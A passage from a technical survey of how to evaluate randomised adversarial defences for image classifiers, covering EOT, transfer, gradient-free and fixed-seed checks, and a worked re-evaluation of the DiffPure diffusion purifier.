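In the oscillator sweep, doubling the number of steps from 50 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points, so the high score is unlikely to be due to too few steps. K stayed at 5 throughout, so the sweep doesn't show how K affects the score. It also doesn't rule out a problem that affects every step, such as a misleading gradient or an unsuitable loss.

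The transformer test provides much weaker evidence. Its attack takes a single step of 2/255, which is only an eighth of the distance from one edge of the budget to the other. The model selects image parts at random only during training, so both draws give the same gradient, averaging them has no effect, and the EOT-PGD result gives no information about a randomised defence. A ten-step attack with momentum reduced the same model's accuracy to 3.1% at the same budget, so the 29.1% accuracy under EOT-PGD greatly overstates its robustness.

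Akkaya and colleagues also summarise robustness as an average over twelve attacks and one Gaussian noise test, which gives 33.3% for this model. A real attacker would use the strongest attack, so the average overstates the model's robustness.

An accuracy curve can flatten even when the model is not robust. Boytsov and colleagues attacked a single model fitted with the front end, using three gradient attacks in turn. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.6% after APGD with cross-entropy, to 92.4% after targeted APGD, and no further after FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. All three attacks relied on the same misleading gradients, but adversarial images made without the front end reduced the same model's accuracy to 15.2%.

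### Comparing white-box PGD with transfer

A white-box attacker can run any transfer attack, so a defence's true white-box accuracy cannot be higher than its accuracy under transfer attacks. If the measured white-box accuracy is higher, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples.

The oscillator classifier was less accurate under transfer attacks than under attacks aimed at it directly. At L∞ ε = 8/255, AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 draws per step, left 76.63% accuracy, while PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 left 70.59%. This six-point gap is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.76 points between five trained copies. The L2 results at ε = 0.5 show the same pattern, with 78.52% accuracy under transfer and 82.11% under white-box PGD.

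*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* acknowledges that AutoAttack did not find the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. This makes 70.59% a better upper limit on robust accuracy than the headline figure. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks would probably reduce that limit further, because the attacks may succeed on different images. For an earlier oscillator network in the same paper, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as expected, with accuracy of 64.98% compared with 67.05% under transfer.

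A transfer attack also worked against the ensemble that had kept 90.8% accuracy. Because the front end barely changes an image, Boytsov and colleagues left it out, ran APGD on the classifier behind it, and gave the resulting images to the full ensemble. Accuracy fell to 18.2 ± 3.6%. By Sharad and colleagues' definition, this is a gray-box attack because its images depend only on the undefended network. It lowered accuracy far more than attacks that computed gradients through the whole system.

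Versions built on ordinary classifiers were tested with a form of BPDA that runs PGD using only the classifier's gradient. Ensembles of three ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 had 3% accuracy under this attack, compared with 89% under standard PGD.

### Attacking without gradients

An attack that uses only the model's outputs has less information than ordinary PGD, so it should normally do worse. Boytsov and colleagues confirmed this on three adversarially trained ResNets without front ends. They used a version of PGD that estimates each gradient from finite differences, by raising and lowering small groups of pixels and comparing the losses. The models' accuracies were 53%, 62% and 65% under this attack, and 42%, 53% and 52% under ordinary PGD.

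Adding the front end to a ResNet-18 reversed the order. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255. Square is the random-search attack also used in the LINAC tests.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square | Finite-difference PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 5 |
| Three ResNet-18s, random choice | 92 | 2 | 76 | 66 |
| Three with front ends, random choice | 91 | 89 | 74 | 64 |

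For the single model with the front end, accuracy of 88% under PGD and 1% under Square is clear evidence of masking. For the ensemble with front ends, the gap shrinks to 15 points, but this doesn't show that any masking is mild, because Square also fails against the ensemble without front ends, which PGD reduces to 2%. Square keeps a change if the loss improves, and when the defence uses a new model for each query, the difference between two models can outweigh the effect of the change. Finite differences have the same problem.

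A weak result from Square on a randomised model is therefore little evidence about the model's gradients. Square left the oscillator classifier with 81.81% accuracy, and the paper presents this as a good sign because AutoAttack reduced accuracy further. But the random starting states may have disrupted Square, and the transfer result suggests the opposite.

### Fixing the seed

Resetting the random number generator before every prediction makes the defence use the same draw each time, so the tester can run PGD without averaging and Square without random interference. For an ensemble that picks one model per prediction, fixing the seed leaves a single model, which can score much lower under attack. In Boytsov and colleagues' tests, the randomised ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy after the full set of attacks, with Square last, while a single model of the same kind kept 41.0%.

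If the fixed and random versions score about the same, the randomness contributes little to the score. If the fixed version scores much lower, the attacker may benefit from knowing the draw, or the attack on the random version may need a larger K. If the fixed version scores much higher, the tester may have counted lucky draws as successes or chosen an unusually favourable seed. Repeating the test with several seeds helps distinguish these explanations.

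Lucas and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, running the same PGD code against both versions of each defence. For randomised smoothing, robust accuracy converged at about five noisy copies per prediction, compared with the 100 its designers used. Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness to combining predictions for several points near the image, which works just as well with fixed noise.

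The energy-based defence adds noise to an image, then adjusts the image in small steps to look more like the training data. Lucas and colleagues tested it with one, two and five parallel runs of this process, at four limits on perturbation size. The random and fixed versions behaved almost identically. The gap between versions was larger for DiffPure when they fixed a single noise pattern.

The result for smoothing is surprising because the attacker knows the fixed noise in advance, which should make the defence easier to beat. Fixing the noise also removes randomised smoothing's mathematical guarantee, which relies on fresh samples. Lucas and colleagues do not explain why losing the guarantee had so little effect in practice.

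A randomised model and its deterministic version can get similar scores that are both too high if PGD fails against them for the same reason. For example, the main oscillator classifier scored 76.63%, and a version trained without random starting states, and with slightly different training settings, scored 76.81%. The random states therefore seem to add little. Since transfer has already shown that the main model's score is too high, it would be useful to run standard AutoAttack and the transfer test on the deterministic version next.

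Determinism also permits a brute-force check that Lucas and colleagues call Subspace Grid-sweep. Searching all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image is impossible, so the tester picks one to six directions and tries a grid of points along them within the perturbation budget. With nine positions in each of six directions, the grid has at most 531,441 points. The tester then runs a random search and PGD in the same subspace and compares the images on which each method fools the model.

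Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the gradient jump. The table gives the percentage of vulnerable images that each method found at L2 ε = 0.5. An image counts as vulnerable if at least one of the methods fooled the model with it.

| Model | Grid | Random search | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
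|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95 | 88 | 63 | 86 | 91 |

PGD with ten starts found every known vulnerable image on the undefended network but missed 14% of them on the defended one. In a six-dimensional search space, PGD with 20 starts found 83% of the known vulnerable images, while a grid search found them all. This comparison shows only whether PGD finds what a plain search finds. It cannot estimate robust accuracy, because most adversarial examples lie outside such a small space.

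### What averaging adds

In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) describe a growing effort to strengthen defences with larger ranges of random transformations. In the full paper, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, they asked whether earlier defences had been random enough to require EOT. They took five published attacks that had each succeeded on every image and repeated them with one random draw per step, adjusting only the number of steps and the step size.

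| Defence | Original steps × draws | Steps with one draw | Success with one draw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Detection by adding noise | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

The attack on random resizing used 200 gradients per image instead of 30,000. Gao and colleagues explain that many small steps, each with a new random draw, already average over the randomness, which suggests that averaging within each step was unnecessary. The earlier attack by Xie and colleagues failed because it used 21 fixed patterns and made no new draws.

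One random draw per step is enough only when the gradients from different draws are mostly similar, so Gao and colleagues conclude that expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several draws, helps only against defences with enough randomness. To compare attacks fairly, they count the total number of gradients, which is the number of steps multiplied by the draws per step. In a test with images rotated at random by up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one draw each and ten steps with five draws each both fooled the model on all 1,000 ImageNet images.

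Boytsov and colleagues found a case where the difference between draws mattered. AutoAttack's version for randomised models runs APGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, using one start for each loss and 20 draws per step. It omits FAB and Square. Boytsov and colleagues added Square and tested whether the combination works on randomised ensembles in general. Each ensemble contained three adversarially trained networks of different designs, without front ends. PGD used 50 steps and five restarts, without EOT.

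| Training ε | PGD on each network, average | PGD on the ensemble | AutoAttack on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30 | 64 | 29 |
| 4/255 | 47 | 67 | 42 |
| 8/255 | 52 | 64 | 47 |

A tester using only plain PGD would have concluded that random selection adds 12 to 34 points of robustness, but AutoAttack removed the whole gain. Averaging gradients over the random choices (EOT) probably explains much of the difference. However, AutoAttack also uses other losses and a better step rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. Against ensembles of three networks with the same design, plain PGD left almost no accuracy even without averaging.

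AutoAttack can therefore handle a randomised ensemble, and its failure on the 90.8% ensemble came from the masked gradients. Averaging 20 misleading gradients reduces the random variation, but the result is still misleading. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a randomised model, but Boytsov and colleagues describe the warning as easy to miss.

### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also argue that random preprocessing has a built-in limit. The classifier has to be accurate on randomly transformed images to be useful, so designers train it on them. This training makes its predictions change less when the transformation changes, which is called being more invariant. If the prediction never changed for any image, including adversarial ones, the defended system would behave exactly like the undefended classifier.

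*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proves a version of this for a simple model. Each input is a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input. The defence adds a random shift with mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker can move the input by ε = 1. The first two columns come from the paper's appendix, and the last is their product.

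| Classifier | Correct before attack | Of these, correct under attack | Correct under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, same threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, threshold adjusted to the shift | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Adjusted threshold and majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

In the second column, robustness rises when the defence first adds the shift, then falls as the designer recovers accuracy. With a majority vote, accuracy and robustness both return to those of the undefended classifier. Gao and colleagues prove that, in this model, the added robustness strictly decreases as invariance increases.

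In the last column, the share of all inputs that survive the attack is always 50%, so the apparent gain at this budget comes entirely from the denominator. The random shift causes errors on inputs near the threshold, and the second column excludes the misclassified inputs. At other budgets, the shift changes the share of all inputs that survive. By the same formulas, the unadjusted threshold gives 61% at ε = 0.5, compared with 69% for no defence, and 39% at ε = 1.5, compared with 31%.

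Gao and colleagues also tested ImageNet and Imagenette models, because results on one-dimensional data may not hold for image classifiers. Robustness again fell after they fine-tuned the model on images processed by its own defence. A tester should therefore evaluate the final, fine-tuned model with the number of votes it will use in deployment. In slides about the work, Gao notes that random defences still make black-box attacks harder and suggests looking for randomness that forces the attacker to solve subproblems whose solutions do not transfer.

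### What a test report should state

A report should give enough detail for others to repeat the test and to judge whether the attack was strong enough:

- **Attacker's knowledge:** every part of the system that the attacker has or lacks, and how the tester trained or chose each source model.
- **Perturbation budget:** the norm, ε and the scale of the pixel values.
- **Randomness:** where it enters, its distribution, when the system makes a new draw, and how many draws it combines into one answer.
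- **Attack settings:** the loss, step size, steps, restarts, draws per step, total gradients per image, any substitute gradients, and the library with its version.
- **Image selection:** how the attack chooses the image it submits, with separate draws for choosing and scoring.
- **Baselines:** accuracy without an attack, success on the source models, and the same attack's success on the undefended network.
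- **Scoring:** the measure of success, the denominator, the numbers of images, draws and independently keyed or trained copies, and confidence intervals that cover all of them.
- **Strength checks:** accuracy as ε, steps, restarts and K increase, together with the transfer, gradient-free and fixed-seed results, including any that contradict the main score.
- **Worst case:** the share of images that survive every attack, as well as the result of each attack.
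- **Materials:** the code, weights, seeds and adversarial images, with any test keys disclosed after scoring.

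## A worked case, diffusion purification

DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) reported in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that DiffPure resisted strong attacks better than adversarially trained networks did. Later attacks with better gradients reversed that ranking. In a gray-box test on ImageNet-type photographs, adversarial images crafted by attacking through a much shorter purifier fooled DiffPure more than half the time.

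### From image to prediction

DiffPure classifies an image x in three stages:

1. It mixes the image with Gaussian noise n, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · n. A setting called t*, between 0 and 1, determines how much noise it adds, and α falls as t* rises.
2. It runs the diffusion model many times. Each run removes some of the noise and adds a smaller amount of new random noise.
3. It gives the cleaned image to the classifier.

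For CIFAR-10 at L∞ ε = 8/255, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 and 100 denoising steps. With the usual noise schedule, the noised input is about 0.95 times the image plus 0.32 times standard Gaussian noise. Diffusion models normally rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0–255 pixel scale, about five times the attacker's limit of 8.

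The noise alone would not protect a linear classifier. A perturbation of 8/255 that follows the signs of the weights shifts the score by about 96m, where m is the average size of a weight, while random noise of this strength typically shifts it by only about 9m. The defence therefore depends on the diffusion model, which has to regenerate the fine detail that the noise obscured and may leave out the perturbation.

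Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy adversarial images become more alike as t* increases. This doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any particular image. Too much noise also destroys the content the classifier needs, so t* has to stay small.

One draw of this defence consists of the initial noise and the noise from all 100 denoising steps. Some versions denoise deterministically, so the initial noise is the only randomness.

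### Why the gradients are expensive

To compute a gradient through the defence, a computer normally stores the internal values of the diffusion network at every denoising step. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and 100 steps are too many for an ordinary graphics card. Attackers have three ways around this:

- **Adjoint method.** A numerical solver reconstructs the intermediate images by running the process in reverse, so memory use stays constant. If the reconstruction drifts, the gradient is wrong.
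- **Shortened purifier.** The attacker removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and computes exact gradients through this substitute.
- **Checkpointing.** The attacker stores only the images between steps and recomputes everything else when needed. This gives the exact gradient but takes longer.

The attack is also slow. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) estimate that an attack through 30 denoising steps, with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws at each PGD step, would take almost ten days on one A100 graphics card. That attack computes about two million gradients for their 512 test images.

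### The original result and its re-evaluation

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, using adjoint gradients and 20 draws per step. On 512 CIFAR-10 images at L∞ ε = 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy. The best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data kept 65.24%.

Lee and Kim repeated the test at the same budget with PGD and EOT, taking 200 steps of 0.007 and averaging 20 draws at each step. They varied how the attacker obtained the gradient, for both DiffPure and a version with deterministic denoising.

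| Defence | Attacker's gradient | Denoising steps in the source | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38 |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Shortened purifier | 20 | 46.84 |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Shortened purifier | 10 | 50.12 |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Shortened purifier | 4 | 62.93 |
| Deterministic denoising, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47 |
| Deterministic denoising, 10 steps | Exact | 10 | 35.96 |
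| Deterministic denoising, 10 steps | Shortened purifier | 4 | 36.41 |

The rows for deterministic denoising are the cleanest comparison because the defence and the attack stayed the same. Replacing adjoint gradients with exact ones lowered accuracy by 34.5 points. The adjoint method doesn't always fail this badly, since Nie and colleagues had used it with AutoAttack against a similar deterministic version and reduced accuracy to 39.86%.

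A four-step source was almost as good as exact gradients against the deterministic version of DiffPure, but much weaker than a 20-step source against DiffPure itself. A tester therefore has to try several source lengths. Lee and Kim tested their own multi-stage purifier with six shortened sources, which left between 55.82% and 62.73% accuracy, and reported the lowest figure.

Under AutoAttack with the shortened purifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60%, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD. PGD ran for twice as many steps, and AutoAttack accepts examples that succeed on a lucky draw, both of which may explain part of the gap.

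BPDA with the identity function was the weakest attack, leaving accuracy at 81.45%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that BPDA assumes a purifier returns something close to the clean image. Diffusion purifiers considerably alter even unattacked images, so the identity function approximates their gradients poorly.

A weak attack can also lead designers to make a defence worse. GDMP, a related purifier, adds guidance that keeps the cleaned image similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested two kinds, one comparing pixel values and the other local structure. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

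| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Pixel values | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Local structure | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Under PGD, guidance that compares pixel values removes more than a third of the robustness, and guidance that compares local structure removes most of it, probably because an output that stays close to the input also keeps more of the perturbation. Under BPDA, guidance appears to raise clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

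The two groups also got conflicting results when they put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues found that the combination improved robustness, but under Lee and Kim's attack, one such classifier scored 69.03% alone and 58.24% behind a purifier.

### Where the figures stand

Results from newer attacks are fairly close to Lee and Kim's. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at L∞ ε = 8/255 for two classifier sizes. *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) each used its own attack.

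| Evaluation | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| *DiffAttack* | 46.88 | – |
| *ADBM* | – | 45.83 |

The retest by Du and colleagues suggested that DiffAttack's figure may include some lucky draws, but their own attack reduced DiffPure to a similar 45.69% with one draw. About 46% is therefore a reasonable upper limit on its robust accuracy for now. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 scored 66.01% under PGD in Lee and Kim's comparison, so DiffPure is about 20 points behind adversarial training, the method it originally beat.

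A different kind of attack has produced much lower figures. DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues published in 2025, makes smooth, low-frequency changes that are hard for a denoiser to remove. It limits them by a measure of how similar two images look, not by an L∞ budget. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a rival purifier, reports that DiffBreak reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The test used 64 images, 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step. Even with so few images, the true figure is unlikely to be above 5%. It is not comparable with the 46%, however, because the attacker could make changes that an L∞ limit of 8/255 would forbid.

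Exact gradients are now practical for some purifiers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used checkpointing to attack purifiers that clean images of web pages for AI agents. Testing the finished images on 32 new random draws changed the results for three purifiers by at most 2.6 points, so lucky draws were not a serious problem. However, the attack had used too few steps. Continuing it to 180 steps on 20 pages lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points (interval 2.5 to 30) for another.

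### One noise pattern or many

Lucas and colleagues tested how much of DiffPure's robustness comes from randomness by making it reuse a fixed set of noise patterns. Under APGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67% with one pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with new noise each time. Rotating three patterns worked as well as new noise. Because the single-pattern version kept 76% of the original's robust accuracy, Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection comes from denoising.

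These numbers are weak evidence for this. The 88% accuracy is close to the 89% that DiffPure's original paper reports on unaltered images, so the attack hardly affected the random version. The 67% is also only an upper limit, and the ratio between the two scores depends on how badly the attack failed on each version.

The result for three patterns also suggests a weak attack. An attacker can compute one gradient for each pattern and average the three exactly, which leaves very little randomness to protect the defence. If accuracy still doesn't fall, the attack probably did not average over the patterns properly.

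The single-pattern version may also not have been fully deterministic. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but Nie and colleagues' standard version adds noise at every denoising step. If the reset fixed only the initial noise, the later steps were still random.

Lee and Kim provide better evidence on the later steps. They used PGD with EOT to compare a sampler that adds noise during denoising (DDPM) with one that does not (DDIM). At t* = 0.1, accuracy was 44.77% with DDPM and 37.15% with DDIM. At t* = 0.2, DDIM was slightly ahead, 51.29% to 50.43%. Nie and colleagues had measured a 31-point gap between random and deterministic denoising and attributed it to randomness, but most of that gap seems to have come from the attack. Lee and Kim's results only partly support Lucas and colleagues' conclusion, because the initial noise was random with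 both samplers. Running PGD with exact gradients while fixing all the noise would test that conclusion directly.

### A gray-box test, step by step

So far, the attackers knew everything about the defence except its next random draw. Lee and Kim also made adversarial examples with one sampler and tested them on the other. Attacking with the wrong sampler raised the defence's accuracy by only 2 to 3 points, so hiding the choice of sampler gives little protection.

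Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, went further and hid the purifier. Their test follows the order that a gray-box evaluation needs:

1. **Fix what the attacker knows.** The attacker has the weights of the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, but not the purifier in front of it, and cannot query the system.
2. **Choose a source.** The attacker puts a DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps in front of the same ResNet-50.
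3. **Run PGD with EOT.** The attack takes 40 steps of 1/255 from a random start at L∞ ε = 4/255, averages five draws per step and keeps the image with the highest loss.
4. **Test on new draws.** Each target purifies the finished image with its own noise.

Wang and colleagues used 500 ImageNet-type photographs that the bare ResNet-50 classified correctly. They also tried the bare classifier and a mean filter as sources. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified. SSNI, DCDefense, ContrastDiff and MimicDiffusion are newer diffusion purifiers.

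| Target | No attack | Source: bare classifier | Source: mean filter | Source: three-step DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 0 | 100.0 | 51.4 | 87.6 |
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
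| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

When Wang and colleagues used the bare classifier as the source for PGD, the attack raised DiffPure's error rate by only 1.2 points. That test alone would have made DiffPure look almost immune. With the short purifier as the source, the error rate rose by 59 points, and at ε = 8/255 the same attack fooled DiffPure 97.8% of the time.

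The paper's headline figure is an average transfer success rate of 80.4%, which includes the undefended classifier. Without that classifier the average is 79.5%, and for the five diffusion purifiers alone it is 72.6%. These rates also include errors that the targets make without an attack. Wang and colleagues say they kept only images that every system classified correctly, but the mean filter, which is deterministic, misclassified 13% of those images without an attack, so the selection cannot have included the purifiers. Correcting for these errors changes DiffPure's rate by at most 4.8 points.

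General damage to the image cannot explain the result either. In a targeted version at ε = 16/255, where only one chosen wrong class counted as a success, the attack through the DDIM source succeeded on DiffPure 66.0% of the time, while PGD on the bare classifier never succeeded.

An undefended classifier can still be a useful source model for stronger attacks. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues described at the start, GRA examples made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled DiffPure 41.3% of the time, though with four times the budget.

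### Why a cheap source can be enough

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of draws per step and the number of denoising steps in the source. The last three columns give the percentage of images misclassified.

| Draws per step | Denoising steps | Minutes per image | No purifier | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 69.0 | 67.4 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.3 | 87.6 | 82.2 | 63.6 |
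| 10 | 3 | 21.4 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 67.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.4 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 64.0 |

Going from one draw to five made a large difference, and ten draws added another 3.8 points on DiffPure, so the attack had not quite converged. Five draws per step also meant five times as many gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that 200 steps with one draw each might have done as well as 40 steps with five. The time jumped at ten draws and at five denoising steps because a memory limit stopped the draws from running in parallel.

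PGD through a purifier with only one denoising step had a success rate of 57.6% on DiffPure, and going from three steps to five added almost nothing. An attacker needs to know only which way to move each pixel value, not the full purifier's output. Short and long purifiers both discard fine patterns and keep larger ones. PGD on a bare classifier finds fine patterns, which DiffPure then removes, but PGD through even a crude diffusion purifier has to find changes that survive cleaning. The mean filter removes too little to make PGD find such changes.

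Short sources look better in these results than in Lee and Kim's, where four steps were clearly too few for DiffPure. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used DDIM, a sampler meant to work in few steps, whereas Lee and Kim took larger steps through DiffPure's own random process. The datasets and budgets differed too.

The source also used the same classifier as the target, so the attacker had to approximate only the purifier. Sharing the classifier must help the attack, but the mean filter's failure shows that it isn't enough. Wang and colleagues warn that public purifiers could expose private systems. Their test supports this warning when a company puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier. If the classifier is also private, the attacker has to train a substitute for it too, and the attack will probably transfer less well.

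Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared sensitivity. They add small random changes to an image, record how each purifier responds at each pixel value, and label the value −1 if the purifier smooths the changes in a consistent direction, 0 if it removes them and +1 if they still affect the output. The resulting maps are similar for every pair of purifiers. But purifiers with different weaknesses can also have similar maps. If two purifiers each left 5% of values sensitive, with no overlap, and smoothed the rest, their maps would have a similarity of 0.8 out of 1. The transfer rates are therefore better evidence of shared weaknesses than the maps are.

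Attacks may not transfer between purifiers either. *TARO* reports that its purifier stayed robust against adversarial images made with DiffBreak on the version of DiffPure that DiffBreak had fully defeated.

### What white-box scores can miss

A defence's white-box accuracy should never be higher than its accuracy under transfer, but DiffPure's published ImageNet scores appear to show the opposite. With a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, Nie and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy from 67.79% to 40.93%, so about 40% of the correctly classified images became misclassified. Lee and Kim's attack lowered it from 71.48% to 38.71%, or about 46%. Wang and colleagues' transfer attack fooled DiffPure on 63.6% of images at the same budget, without using DiffPure's own gradients. The three tests used different photographs, so the gap is approximate, but its size suggests that both white-box attacks missed many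 adversarial examples.

A defence evaluated with the recommended white-box procedure still needs a transfer test. SSNI sets the amount of noise separately for each image, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) evaluated it with Lee and Kim's shortened-purifier gradients throughout. Transfer attacks still fooled it 91.2% of the time, more often than any of the other diffusion purifiers. BPDA with the identity function also fooled SSNI 64.0% of the time, against 15.8% for DiffPure, which suggests that SSNI changes many images less and lets more of the perturbation through.

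A designer can check for this with modest compute by attacking a three-step purifier and submitting the images to the full defence. At 2.3 minutes per image, 500 images take about 19 hours.
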